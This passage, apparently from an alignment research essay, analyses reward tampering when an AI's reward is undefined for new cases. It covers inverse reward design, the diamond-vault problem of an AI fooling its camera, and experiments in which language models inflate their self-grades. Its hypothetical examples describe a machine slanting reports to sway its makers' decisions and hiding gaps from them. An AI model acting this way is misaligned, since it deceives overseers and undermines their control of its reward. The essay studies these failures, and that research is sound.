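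The maps were small, and the robot had to solve a complete planning problem many times just to form its posterior. The paper describes using the posterior to ask the designer questions as the likely next advance. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps that framework and assumes only that the possible true rewards have a prior and that the posterior is feasible to approximate. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) builds on the same cautious planning, in which the robot prefers actions whose reward varies little across the candidate rewards.

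Related methods now apply to more complicated systems. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against a whole set of plausible rewards, namely those that correlate well enough with the true one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with language models that write several answers and return the one with the highest estimated reward. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate $\hat r$:

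$$\hat r_{\text{LCB}} = \hat r - \lambda \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how unsure the estimate is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, an answer with an estimate of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.4 loses to one with 0.7 and 0.1.

Both methods assume a single true reward that the system doesn't know. If the true reward has two readings, a candidate may correlate well with one and badly with the other, and nothing determines whether it belongs in the set. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to the problem of an unsettled reward, because it gives less weight to a reward when both the model and people are uncertain about it. People may well hesitate because their concept doesn't cover the case. But they may also hesitate because they can't see what is going on, and they can be confident even when their concept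 doesn't cover the case.

### What inverse reward design takes for granted

Inverse reward design also assumes that a true reward exists, since its posterior gives the probability that a given $w^*$ is the true one. If the reward is undefined, that probability has no meaning. The cautious planning is less affected than the rest of the method, because a worst case over a set doesn't depend on how likely its members are. A designer could replace the sample of candidates with the admissible readings and leave the planning unchanged.

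The more serious limitation is that the agent can be unsure about lava only if its features allow lava to have a value of its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if Lavaland described terrain by its colour on the map. A simple calculation shows how badly. The target is yellow, which is full red plus full green. Say that grass is half-strength green, and lava is full red. Let the reward be $a$ times the red plus $b$ times the green, with a target worth 1 and grass worth −0.2, as in the harder experiments. Then

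$$a + b = 1, \qquad 0.5\,b = -0.2,$$

so $b$ is −0.4 and $a$ is 1.4. Lava is therefore worth 1.4, more than the target. The robot would head for it without any sense of doubt, because it has worked out the value of lava from things it knows.

An ontology shift can put an agent in this position. If the diamond machine can't measure isotopes, it has no weight on carbon-14 to be uncertain about. And if its new model contains no type-6 objects, its posterior is over the weight on a feature the model no longer has.

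### Caution when a reward splinters

Armstrong's account of splintering adds a way for an agent to notice new features. He proposes that an agent become cautious when its reward splinters, and very cautious when it splinters badly. These are also good times to ask people for feedback, since asking constantly would be impractical. He considers this approach very similar to inverse reward design, except that he treats the agent as having a known reward on features that may splinter, rather than an unknown reward on fixed features. He also thinks it gives the agent a reason to be more careful in some places than in others, which quantilisation does not.

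The designers settled the case of the white cat, but they may never have settled others. In those cases, Armstrong says the agent needs some way to resolve the ambiguity and should know that asking isn't enough.

An AI can be cautious without avoiding situations where its reward is unclear. For an AI that can't tell whether its reward is for happy people or for videos of them, Armstrong suggests maximising the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards. Suppose it has ten units of effort, and each unit produces one happy person or three videos. Maximising the plain sum would produce 30 videos and no happy people. With logarithms, the AI spends five units on each, producing five happy people and 15 videos. The designers lose half of what they might have had, which is much better than losing everything. This works because neither candidate reward penalises what the other one favours. If one of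 them penalised the videos, the AI would be back to looking for an outcome that is acceptable under both.

The drawback of caution is that unfamiliar things are often good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. This is because the row in the table above where the unknown terrain is worth +10 has no effect on the robot's choice.

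New situations are also very common. Suppose an agent tracks 50 independent features, and in any given situation each has a 5% chance of taking a value that never occurred in training. The chance that at least one of them is new is then $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%, so an agent that stopped for every novelty would rarely act. Armstrong found the same problem with a reward that penalises situations for being improbable under the training model, and he calls this approach almost certainly too restrictive. If time is one of the features, the penalty applies to everything that happens after training. If the people in the training data all shared some trait, it also applies to situations involving anyone who lacks that trait. He suggests adding more varied examples and exempting some features, such as time, by hand, but choosing the exemptions means deciding which differences matter to the reward.

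Splintering is a narrower test than novelty because it requires the natural refactorings to disagree, not just something to have changed. One reader compared refining a model to a human assistant feeling surprised and confused, and having a reward splinter to the assistant feeling torn, and said we would want the assistant to check with us in either state. Alarms of this kind will have false positives. *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* considers a circuit that detects when an AI is confused, and notes that it might signal model splintering or only a narrow misunderstanding about protein dynamics. Such alarms will also miss things. Another reader told Armstrong that uncertainty measures are great for suppressing many kinds of failure but will disappoint anyone who expects them to catch every bad situation. Armstrong replied that detection was a matter of degree.

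### The diamond in the vault

Designers could ask the system directly whether things are as they seem, instead of relying on an alarm. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), with the example of a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's devices. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions whose videos they will like.

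Some of those actions will be too complicated for people to follow. The AI might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have represented the swap. The aim is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal workings and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

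The obvious approach is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to label, and hope that it remains honest on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both perform perfectly in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representations into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so its answer is yes whenever the camera shows a diamond. If people make even one mistake in the labels, the human simulator fits the data better, as wireheading did in Armstrong's examples.

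They then look for a way to favour the translator. You might penalise complicated reporters, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the more the predictor's model differs from ours, the more complicated the translation has to be, and eventually the translator is more complicated than the simulator. They find a counterexample to each strategy they analyse, though a few of these leave room for further work.

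Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to narrow elicitation, in which a failure counts only if the reporter is unambiguously wrong about something people already understand. They think there is a good chance that this is enough, because an AI that keeps people safe gives them time to become wiser and settle the hard questions themselves. And if it's no longer clear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, "something has already gone wrong", so the AI should avoid that future anyway.

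They also turn unclear questions into clear ones by asking where a thing came from. If an AI assembles something like a strawberry out of atoms, there may be no clear answer to whether the result is a strawberry. But it clearly wasn't picked from a plant descended from plants that existed before the AI. Likewise, the owner of the vault can ask whether the stone looks the same as yesterday simply because nothing has happened to it. If someone has replaced the stone, the answer is no, even if no jeweller could classify the replacement.

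This also has limits. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. People had no explanation for the 7 beyond chance, so narrow elicitation wouldn't report the machines. A future can therefore look clear on every question people know how to ask and still contain something they would want to know about. If Bob instead names the capital of France only because a machine moved his neurons, a good reporter shouldn't say he learned the answer at school.

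### A reporter that never wrongly says yes

A response to ARC's request for feedback on its report tries to show that a safe reporter of this kind would be suspiciously powerful. Its writers consider one question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and a set $C$ of cases in which the question has a definite answer. People can answer it perfectly in a smaller, easy set $E_0$. The reporter has to meet two requirements:

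- It is conservative, which means that it never says yes when the answer is no. It may say no when the answer is yes.
- It is helpful, which means that it says yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Suppose there is a method that always produces such a reporter, given labels for the easy set and a predictor that computes something relevant. A reporter trained on $E_0$ answers yes to some new case, and because it is conservative, that answer is correct. Adding the case to the labelled ones gives a larger easy set, $E_1$. A new reporter, trained on $E_1$ with a new predictor, must then answer yes to something outside $E_1$, and so on. If a suitable predictor is always available, the process can continue until it has covered every case in $C$, and the few cases that people could label would be enough to produce an oracle that is right about all of them.

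The writers doubt that this is possible. As situations become stranger, people revise their concepts in ways guided by their purposes. At a paragliding event that one of the writers attended, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, until a very experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local licence. The organisers could have fitted this pilot in in several sensible ways, and they chose one that suited their aims. A reporter that extends "diamond" to every strange case would have to make the same kinds of choices as its owners, so it would need a lot of information about their values. But its training data contained only answers to a factual question about diamonds. A reporter could instead stop before it reached the strange cases, but the writers think it would need the same information to identify where to stop. They intend the iteration to discredit the assumptions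 behind it, and they say they have no formal proof of impossibility.

### Replies to the argument

Of the objections readers raised, the most important for a partly defined reward is that a true answer doesn't have to exist in every case. If someone takes the diamond apart and rebuilds it from its molecules, the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and a planner that looks for a definite yes will choose another plan. Similarly, an AI can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without being able to say, for every arrangement of molecules, whether it is a person.

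Another reader pointed out that the set $C$ changes its meaning during the argument. At first it contains only the cases in which the question has a clear answer. The argument's later objection, that the oracle would need to know people's values, relies on cases where the answer depends on context and purpose, which the original definition excludes. An oracle for only the clear cases would be impressive but wouldn't have to make anyone's choices for them. If $C$ also includes unclear cases, there is little reason to believe that a conservative and helpful reporter always exists.

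The iteration may also continue forever without making useful progress. In the response's second example, the reporter must judge whether an essay in Hungarian is about astrology. Suppose the easy essays have fewer than 100,000 characters. One reader proposed a trivial improvement, which is to delete a space from the end of an essay and classify what is left. Each round then handles essays that are one character longer, provided they end in enough spaces, but the reporter never learns to judge an essay with 100,001 characters of actual text. The writers accepted that they might need a stronger requirement, such as each round solving some percentage of the remaining cases.

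Several readers objected that iteration can't create information, so if the labelled cases don't determine the answer in some strange case, feeding the reporter its own answers won't help. Small doubts also accumulate. If each new yes has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 of them are all correct is only 37%. The writers suggested training separate reporters on cameras, lidar and microphones and accepting a yes only when all of them agree. A reader replied that no two kinds of sensor data are completely independent, because the same laws of physics govern both. The writers' better answer to the main objection was that the rounds might be the steps of one long inference from information already in the labels. Both they and their critics doubted that the labels contain that much information.

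One reader thought the argument didn't need iteration. Two meanings of the question can give the same answers in every easy case but different answers in some new case. A reporter that has only the easy cases can't tell which meaning its owners have in mind. Answering yes in the new case would be wrong under one of the meanings, so a reporter that must never wrongly answer yes has to answer no. The writers objected that by this reasoning nobody could teach a program to distinguish cats from dogs. But the reporter is guaranteed never to make a certain kind of mistake, and an image classifier isn't. If odd meanings like "grue" count too, the reporter can never answer yes in any new case. A useful guarantee therefore has to rest on something besides the easy labels, such as an assumption about which meanings are worth considering.

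### The mirror-imaged dog

One reader suggested a simple way to decide when a reporter should not answer. If every pilot in the easy cases was either both licensed and experienced or neither, the reporter could detect a pilot who was only one of the two and give no answer. The writers agreed that they wanted something like this, but gave an example in which it is hard to say which changes matter.

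Suppose a robotic surgeon could treat a pet dog by turning its whole body into its mirror image. Every organ would work and the dog would look healthy. But many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the mirror-imaged dog would starve on any food that exists on Earth. An owner who had never heard of this wouldn't think to ask about food, and even an autopsy would show normal organs. If the AI mirror-imaged the diamond in the vault instead, the owner would lose nothing.

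A reporter should accept that a dog is still healthy after it crosses the room or turns around. Mirror-imaging is about as simple a change, but it is harmless to a diamond and fatal to a dog, and nothing in the geometry shows this difference. The writers conclude that the reporter would have to know what people value in each. Designers could forbid mirror-imaging, but the writers expect that some other change would then cause the same problem.

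The dog is a poor example of an undefined reward, because an owner who learned that it would starve would reject the treatment. Asking whether the dog could eat would expose the problem, but nobody thinks to ask. An agent that only has to stay among clear cases can also make coarser distinctions than the writers require. It can refuse to mirror-image anything, though this would rule out a few harmless plans involving diamonds. The writers object that a system with fewer broad bans would outperform it.

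So the iteration argument doesn't show that a safe reporter is impossible. An agent can stop in time without knowing everything people value, but it needs some information about which differences matter to them. Designers can supply part of this with varied examples, such as healthy dogs in many positions. But those examples cover only the differences somebody thought to vary, and the dog's owner had never heard of the difference in this case.

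## Letting people decide new cases as they arise

When a machine meets a case that its designers never considered, they could decide it then. The makers of the diamond machine would not have to settle in advance whether stones made of carbon-14 count as diamonds. Once they learned of such stones, they would decide, and their answer would become the true reward for those stones. Their decision would set the true reward instead of revealing one that already existed. Even a hasty decision would count, so this also differs from defining the true reward as whatever they would conclude on careful reflection.

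A decision rules out some of the admissible readings. If the machine has made ten carbon-14 diamonds and the observed reward is 10, the gap is either 10 or 0 until the makers decide whether the stones count. If they don't count, the gap is 10. The makers also have to say whether the decision covers stones already made. If it doesn't, the gap for those stones stays unsettled.

### Contracts with gaps

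Lawyers and economists know this arrangement from contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every state of the world, and people can hardly ever write one. They can't foresee everything, they can't always describe what they do foresee, and drafting takes time and money. Even a simple order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

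Parties to a contract sometimes leave gaps deliberately because they expect to know more later. They may prefer to renegotiate then, or to let a court decide with better information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same choice in reward design, where designers can work out a fuller reward now or postpone some decisions until they have learned more.

The main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later there is a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward covers only boxes. A human worker paid only to carry boxes would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but courts and customs fill the gap, and she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. She and her employer both know this when they sign, and both expect the process that fills the gap to be neutral.

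Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a robot that can predict what the people around it would condemn in a particular context, and treat that as a loss. They don't suggest programming in a list of norms, because norms vary too much. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods.

The comparison explains well why gaps exist and why it can be sensible to leave them. It also helps with the vase, because the community already had a view about breaking other people's things. But when the makers of the diamond machine first hear about isotopes, there may be no custom for a robot to predict. A court could still rule on carbon-14, but the ruling would create the missing term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave open whether robots will need special legal institutions to resolve ambiguities.

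The comparison is weaker in other respects. Outside penalties, such as fines and a bad reputation, are hard to apply to a machine, although designers could train it to count predicted disapproval against an action. Machines also don't bargain over their rewards as people bargain over pay, but they might still withhold information. Someone negotiating a contract may not mention a missing contingency because doing so would give away valuable information. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how a robot that predicts people may rewrite its reward could stay quiet so that they keep the old one. A judge can hear both sides of a dispute, but the makers of the diamond machine may learn about carbon-14 only from the machine.

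### What old preferences settle about new outcomes

Decision theorists have studied how your old beliefs and preferences should constrain your new ones when you become aware of something you had never thought of. Ordinary Bayesian learning doesn't cover this, because it rules out possibilities from a fixed list, and here the list changes.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of a cinema that will show either a French or a German film, which you expect to be a thriller or a comedy. You might realise that the language could be easy or difficult, which splits each possibility in two. Or you might realise that the film could be a drama, which was not on your list at all. They call the first change refinement and the second expansion. (Both keep the old distinctions, so both are refinements in Armstrong's broader sense.)

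The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for beliefs. The new possibilities take their probability from the old ones in proportion, so the old ones keep their relative likelihoods:

$$\frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)},$$

where $P$ is your probability before the discovery and $P^+$ your probability after it. If you thought a German film was twice as likely as a French one, you should still think so after you remember that dramas exist.

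They derive the rule from conditions on preferences. When someone discovers a new consequence, two conditions connect the new preferences to the old:

- Invariant risk preferences: you rank gambles over the old consequences as you did before.
- Awareness consistency: if two acts have the same results in all the new states of the world, you rank them as you did before.

These assumptions and the standard axioms of expected utility imply that your new utility function agrees with your old one on all the old consequences, but they don't determine the utility of the new consequence.

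Suppose the makers of the diamond machine assign a utility of 0 to producing no diamond, 0.6 to producing a flawed one and 1 to producing a perfect one. The raw material is equally likely to be clean or dirty. Process 1 makes a perfect diamond from clean material and nothing from dirty material, so its expected utility is 0.5. Process 2 always makes a flawed diamond, so its expected utility is 0.6.

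The makers then learn that the material might be carbon-14, and give this a probability of 0.1. The probabilities of clean and dirty material drop to 0.45 each under the rule. Both processes turn carbon-14 into a carbon-14 diamond, which has an unknown utility $v$. A new Process 3 is the same as Process 2, except that it stops if it detects radioactivity.

| Utility $v$ of a carbon-14 diamond | Process 1 | Process 2 | Process 3 |
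|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

Process 2 beats Process 1 by 0.09 in every row. Awareness consistency requires this because the two processes do the same thing with carbon-14. But whether Process 2 beats Process 3 depends only on $v$, and every value of $v$ satisfies both conditions.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge a similar limit for beliefs. Their theory doesn't predict the probability of a new event, but they note that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't predict prior probabilities either. In both theories, the probabilities come from the person's preferences. The value of a carbon-14 diamond would likewise have to come from the makers' new preferences, so the theory needs their decision as an input. Karni and Vierø (2016) go further and assign a utility to consequences that nobody can yet imagine. A machine could use that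 utility to decide how wary to be of surprises in general, but not to work out what a particular surprise is worth once people understand it. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, take an agent's basic values as given and leave the analysis of those values to others.

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the rule for old possibilities is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new concept can change how you understand the old ones. Suppose you know that the cinema caters to beginners, and that easy French films are much more common than easy German ones. Once you think about difficulty, you might reasonably decide that a French film is more likely after all. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to such counterexamples by separating becoming aware of something new from extending your beliefs to it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø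 (2020) let a discovery rule out states that previously seemed possible, which is closer to replacing the old model.

Values can shift in the same way. When the makers hear that carbon-14 diamonds decay, they might realise they care about durability and start to value ordinary diamonds less if they have cracks. Their decision would then both fill a gap in the true reward and change the reward in cases that used to be clear.

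### A decision that the agent can sway

The main difficulty with letting people decide is that the agent may influence them. Suppose carbon-14 diamonds are easy for the machine to make, and the camera gives an observed reward of 1 for each. The machine makes ten and describes them to its makers, who have no settled view on whether such stones count. They decide that the stones don't count if the machine tells them that the stones are radioactive and slowly turn into nitrogen, but that they do count if it mentions only the sparkle and the six protons.

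| Report | Observed reward | True reward after the decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Slanted | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the outcome definition, a machine tampers if it increases the gap relative to the baseline. The slanted report reduces the gap to zero, so a machine that slants its report isn't tampering if the baseline is the full report, while a machine that gives the full report is tampering if the baseline is the slanted one.

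In Carroll and colleagues' example, the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but his original rating of −100 could still be used to criticise the result. The makers had no such earlier rating of carbon-14 diamonds.

To exclude decisions based on slanted reports, the proposal needs an account of improper influence that doesn't refer to the true reward. Once the makers learn about the decay, they might say they would never have agreed, but that is a second decision, which the machine may also be able to influence. We also can't identify an improper decision by the gap it leaves, because the size of the gap depends on which decision counts, so the test would be circular.

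### Learning that the agent can't steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, examine agents that learn their reward function while they act on it. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career a parent recommends. The child can earn a reward of 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

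They call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function that it expects, on average, to end up with. A stricter standard is that the process should be uninfluenceable, so that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$. The agent's history $h$ of actions and observations then matters only as evidence about those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

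Here $\eta$ is a fixed rule that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ in each environment. If the parents always agree, the child's learning is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals the answer they share.

A process can be unriggable and still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins instead. The chance of ending up with a reward for white's victory is one half whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch.

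Deciding cases as they arise does badly by these standards. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. The makers' decision about carbon-14 is such a modification, and it depends on what the machine has shown them.

### What people would have decided

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate a possible repair. If you tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't affect what is inside. If you tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward. You could instead tell it to maximise whatever the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no evidence about what would otherwise have been there.

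Everitt and colleagues develop the same idea as a counterfactual reward function. Designers choose a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ that isn't optimised for reward and should have little influence on people. The agent predicts what reward function people would have given it if it had followed that policy, then pursues that function in the actual world. On the board of rocks and diamonds, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ might walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the weights correctly, so it collects diamonds.

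They also discuss a second uninfluenceable method, in which the agent treats everything people tell it as evidence about the intended reward function. This method does not help here because it assumes that the intended reward already has a value for carbon-14.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method on a small board. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south, and the agent earns the 10 or the 1 only by reaching the item that matches the reward function. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward. If the ordinary agent asks nobody, it averages the two reward functions.

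| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but still has to walk over to hear it. In the second, it avoids asking because either answer would lower its expected reward. A diamond machine could avoid mentioning carbon-14 for the same reason. The counterfactual agent does better in every row, but only because the example defines the mother's answer as correct. If the safe policy had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been correct, so when people disagree, whoever chooses the safe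 policy can determine the true reward.

New concepts raise a more serious problem. Suppose $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ makes the diamond machine stand idle. Its makers would never have seen a carbon-14 diamond and might never have learned about neutrons, so they would not have made a decision about such diamonds. The counterfactual envelope would contain only their old reward, which is undefined for carbon-14.

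The method protects people's judgement from manipulation, but it can also make the agent ignore what they learn in the actual world. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may disregard a real update if people wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. Suppose the makers learn about isotopes from an independent chemist who visits only because the machine is running. If they then tell the machine not to make carbon-14 diamonds, it may carry on following their earlier, less informed judgement, because under $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ they would never have given that instruction.

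Predictions about what people would have decided can be uncertain as well. If there is a 70% chance that the makers would have counted carbon-14 diamonds, an agent that maximises expected reward will value each one at 0.7. The makers might consider either 0 or 1 sensible and 0.7 absurd. A better prediction could remove uncertainty about how the makers think, but if their decision would have depended on chance events, such as which of them spoke first, there may be no single answer to predict.

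Everitt and colleagues suggest letting people change the learning process itself. The agent would plan as if the current process would stay in place, so it would have no reason to resist a change. Its makers could then switch off the counterfactual method and give their new decision directly. But they would first have to know that a decision was needed, and an agent with no interest in changing its reward has no particular reason to tell them.

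### Whether informing people can be neutral

The designers could choose a safe policy that informs people, such as one that gives the makers a lesson on isotopes, lets them ask questions, and then stops. The agent would pursue whatever they would have decided after that lesson. If people fixed the lesson in advance, the agent couldn't tailor it to the answer it preferred. But nobody in 1750 could have written a lesson on isotopes, and a general instruction, such as "explain any new distinction that matters", leaves the agent to judge what matters.

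Even an accurate lesson may push people towards one answer. A chemist would introduce carbon-14 as a kind of carbon, and a jeweller as a material that doesn't last. Both descriptions are true, but a lesson that included both would still have to put one first. The English colonists who called American hares "rabbits" might have chosen a different word if they had learned earlier, by sending ferrets into burrows, that the animals didn't live there.

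The amount of detail can matter too. Karni and Vierø describe a theory by Ahn and Ergin in which people's evaluation of an act depends on how the possible events are described. In that theory, people can give the parts of an event probabilities that add up to more than they would give the whole. For example, the makers might see a 10% chance that "something will go wrong" with a carbon-14 diamond. If a lesson lists discolouration, cracking, weight loss and a radiation hazard separately, they might give each 4%, for a total of 16%, even if no two can happen together. Someone could make the stones look riskier this way without saying anything false. Reverse Bayesianism doesn't allow this, but it is a rule for rational belief, not a description of how people respond to a lesson.

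The lesson may not need to be perfectly neutral. If the makers would reach the same decision after the chemist's lesson, the jeweller's lesson or any other fair and reasonably complete one, the choice of lesson doesn't matter. Their informed judgement would then be a good standard, and an agent that used a slanted report to get a different decision would have created a gap. But the case would be settled in much the same way as one where all reasonable reflection converges, so the makers would mostly be recording an answer that was already available.

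If different fair explanations lead people to different decisions, whoever chooses the explanation helps to create the true reward. Designers can at least prevent the agent from making that choice, since its reward depends on it. They could ask a chemist and a jeweller who gain nothing from the result to explain the stones separately, and accept a decision only if the makers reach it whichever expert they hear first. If the order changes the decision, the makers can leave carbon-14 undecided and tell the machine not to make it.

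## Definitions of tampering that do not use a true reward

The outcome definition does not count the diamond machine's slanted report about carbon-14 as tampering, because the report leaves no gap. The definition also may not determine whether an agent tampered when the true reward is undefined. Other definitions are based on how the agent influenced its reward, and some of them determine whether it tampered regardless of the outcome's value.

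### Tampering as broken conditions

Designers of a reward process make assumptions, for instance that the agent won't rewrite the program that computes the reward or avoid the people who correct it. Everitt and colleagues call these assumptions intended-RF conditions, where RF stands for "reward function". While the conditions hold, the designers expect the implemented reward function, the one that runs, to match the one they intended, at least once people have corrected it. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

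The board with changeable weights is an example. Two of its tiles hold the weights for diamonds and rocks, and a third represents the user. The weights start out reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks, and the user corrects both if the agent steps on the user tile. This tile is directly below the agent's starting cell, so the agent can walk over it or go around it. The conditions are that the agent doesn't go around the user tile or step on the weight tiles.

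| Agent's route | Diamond weight | Rock weight | Tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the user tile | +1 | −1 | No |
| Around the user | −1 | +1 | Yes |
| Around the user, then onto the diamond tile | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Around the user, then onto both weight tiles | +1 | −1 | Yes |

Everitt and colleagues represent the conditions as a set of state–action pairs, so on this board a record of where the agent went and what it did there is enough to decide whether it tampered. Suppose the agent delivers only the diamond lodged in a rock, whose true reward could be +1, −1 or 0. The gap is then undefined on every route, but the last column of the table stays the same.

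The two definitions can disagree even about ordinary diamonds. In the last row, the agent ends up with the intended weights, so it produces no gap and the outcome definition does not count its action as tampering. The conditions definition does, because the designers were relying on the user to set the weights. They have no assurance that an agent that sets its own weights will get them right next time.

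Designers still have the intended reward in mind when they choose the conditions. But they can do this by thinking about clear cases, and nobody has to consult the intended reward again to check whether a condition has failed. The drawback is that this check gives less information. It shows that an agent that walks over the user tile and delivers the lodged stone hasn't tampered, but leaves open whether the agent did well.

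Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the camera separately, as changing, beyond an intended range, how its readings depend on the task. The range includes the agent turning its head but not sticking pictures of diamonds on the lens. This definition still depends on what counts as a diamond. If you take a hexagonal stone out of the goal area and the count stays the same, the camera is working as intended only if such stones weren't supposed to count.

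### Which part of the world is the reward function

Everitt and colleagues admit that nobody can tell whether an agent has tampered with a reward function in a standard MDP. That depends on the conditions and on which part of the environment the designers interpret as the reward function, and an MDP contains neither.

If the weights are part of the state, the reward is a fixed function of the state, and stepping on a weight tile changes the state just as pushing a rock does. The same states, actions, transitions and rewards could describe a game in which the player visits a shop to raise the price of rocks, and stepping on the tile would then be good play. The two descriptions differ only in what the designers take the tiles to represent.

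Experimenters can decide what counts as tampering when they build an environment. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) designates one of the available actions as tampering, so identifying it doesn't require measuring a gap between the agent's reward and a true reward. The agents had a bounded reward, modelled on how an organism keeps its needs satisfied. In a task called DoorKey, they solved 71 of 80 training runs when the tampering action was unavailable, but only 2 of 80 when it was available. In another task, KeyCorridor, they solved all 20 runs without the action and none with it, although the experimenters had expected them to solve 6 with it. The experimenters needed a programmed task to show how much harm the tampering caused, but not to define tampering.

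### When the conditions splinter

Outside an experiment, designers state the conditions in words such as "user", "source code" and "feedback", which can splinter just as "diamond" did.

One condition for avoiding tampering is that the agent doesn't change the reward function's source code. But if the reward function is a neural network trained on people's feedback, its code may determine almost nothing about what it rewards, and an agent could change the feedback without changing the code. Everitt and colleagues cover this with another condition, that the agent doesn't tamper with the feedback that trains the function. That condition is circular as a definition of tampering, so designers have to specify which kinds of influence on the feedback count.

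"Feedback from the user" can be just as unclear. Suppose an agent writes summaries, and one of the conditions is that every rating comes from the user. She falls behind on rating and asks the agent to sort out the backlog, so it starts copies of itself to rate the summaries. The condition fails if "the user" means only the person, but it may still hold if the term includes anything that acts on her instructions. The designers never considered copies, so both readings may be admissible, in which case it's unsettled whether the agent tampered. If she had told the agent not to let any program rate the summaries, the condition would fail on both readings.

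Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, study a simpler case, in which a model grades its own work. They call an action $a$ task-focused if it affects the observation $o$ only through the resulting state $s'$:

$$O(o \mid s', a) = O(o \mid s').$$

Wireheading means exploiting the reward's dependence on the observation by choosing an action that isn't task-focused. This definition doesn't mention the intended reward, but it depends on what counts as part of the state. If the state includes the camera lens, sticking a picture on the lens is task-focused, because the picture affects the observation through the state.

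Africa and Ting prove that wireheading is optimal under strong assumptions. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a wireheading action that earns 1 is always available, and that no task-focused action earns more than some $r_{\text{task}} < 1$ on average. An agent that chooses a task-focused action therefore loses at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ on average. It can't recover this loss later, because it could have earned the maximum reward of 1 at every later step anyway.

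In Africa and Ting's experiments, a model writes an answer and a grade for it, and in one condition the grade is the reward. Taken literally, the definition then counts honest grades as tampering along with inflated ones, because every grade directly sets the reward. To tell the two apart, Africa and Ting compare the grades with an outside measure of accuracy. On one-sentence news summaries, the grades exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it.

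ROUGE measured accuracy by comparing the wording with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score badly, so some of the 0.55 may come from the measure rather than overconfidence. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, because they differed only in whether the grade set the reward. The models were small, though, and giving yourself a high grade is a very simple way to tamper.

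### Tampering as an incentive

Another approach is to ask whether an agent has a reason to influence its reward process. Researchers study this with causal influence diagrams, which have a square for each decision, a circle for each relevant part of the environment and a diamond for the reward. Arrows show what affects what and which information the agent has when it decides.

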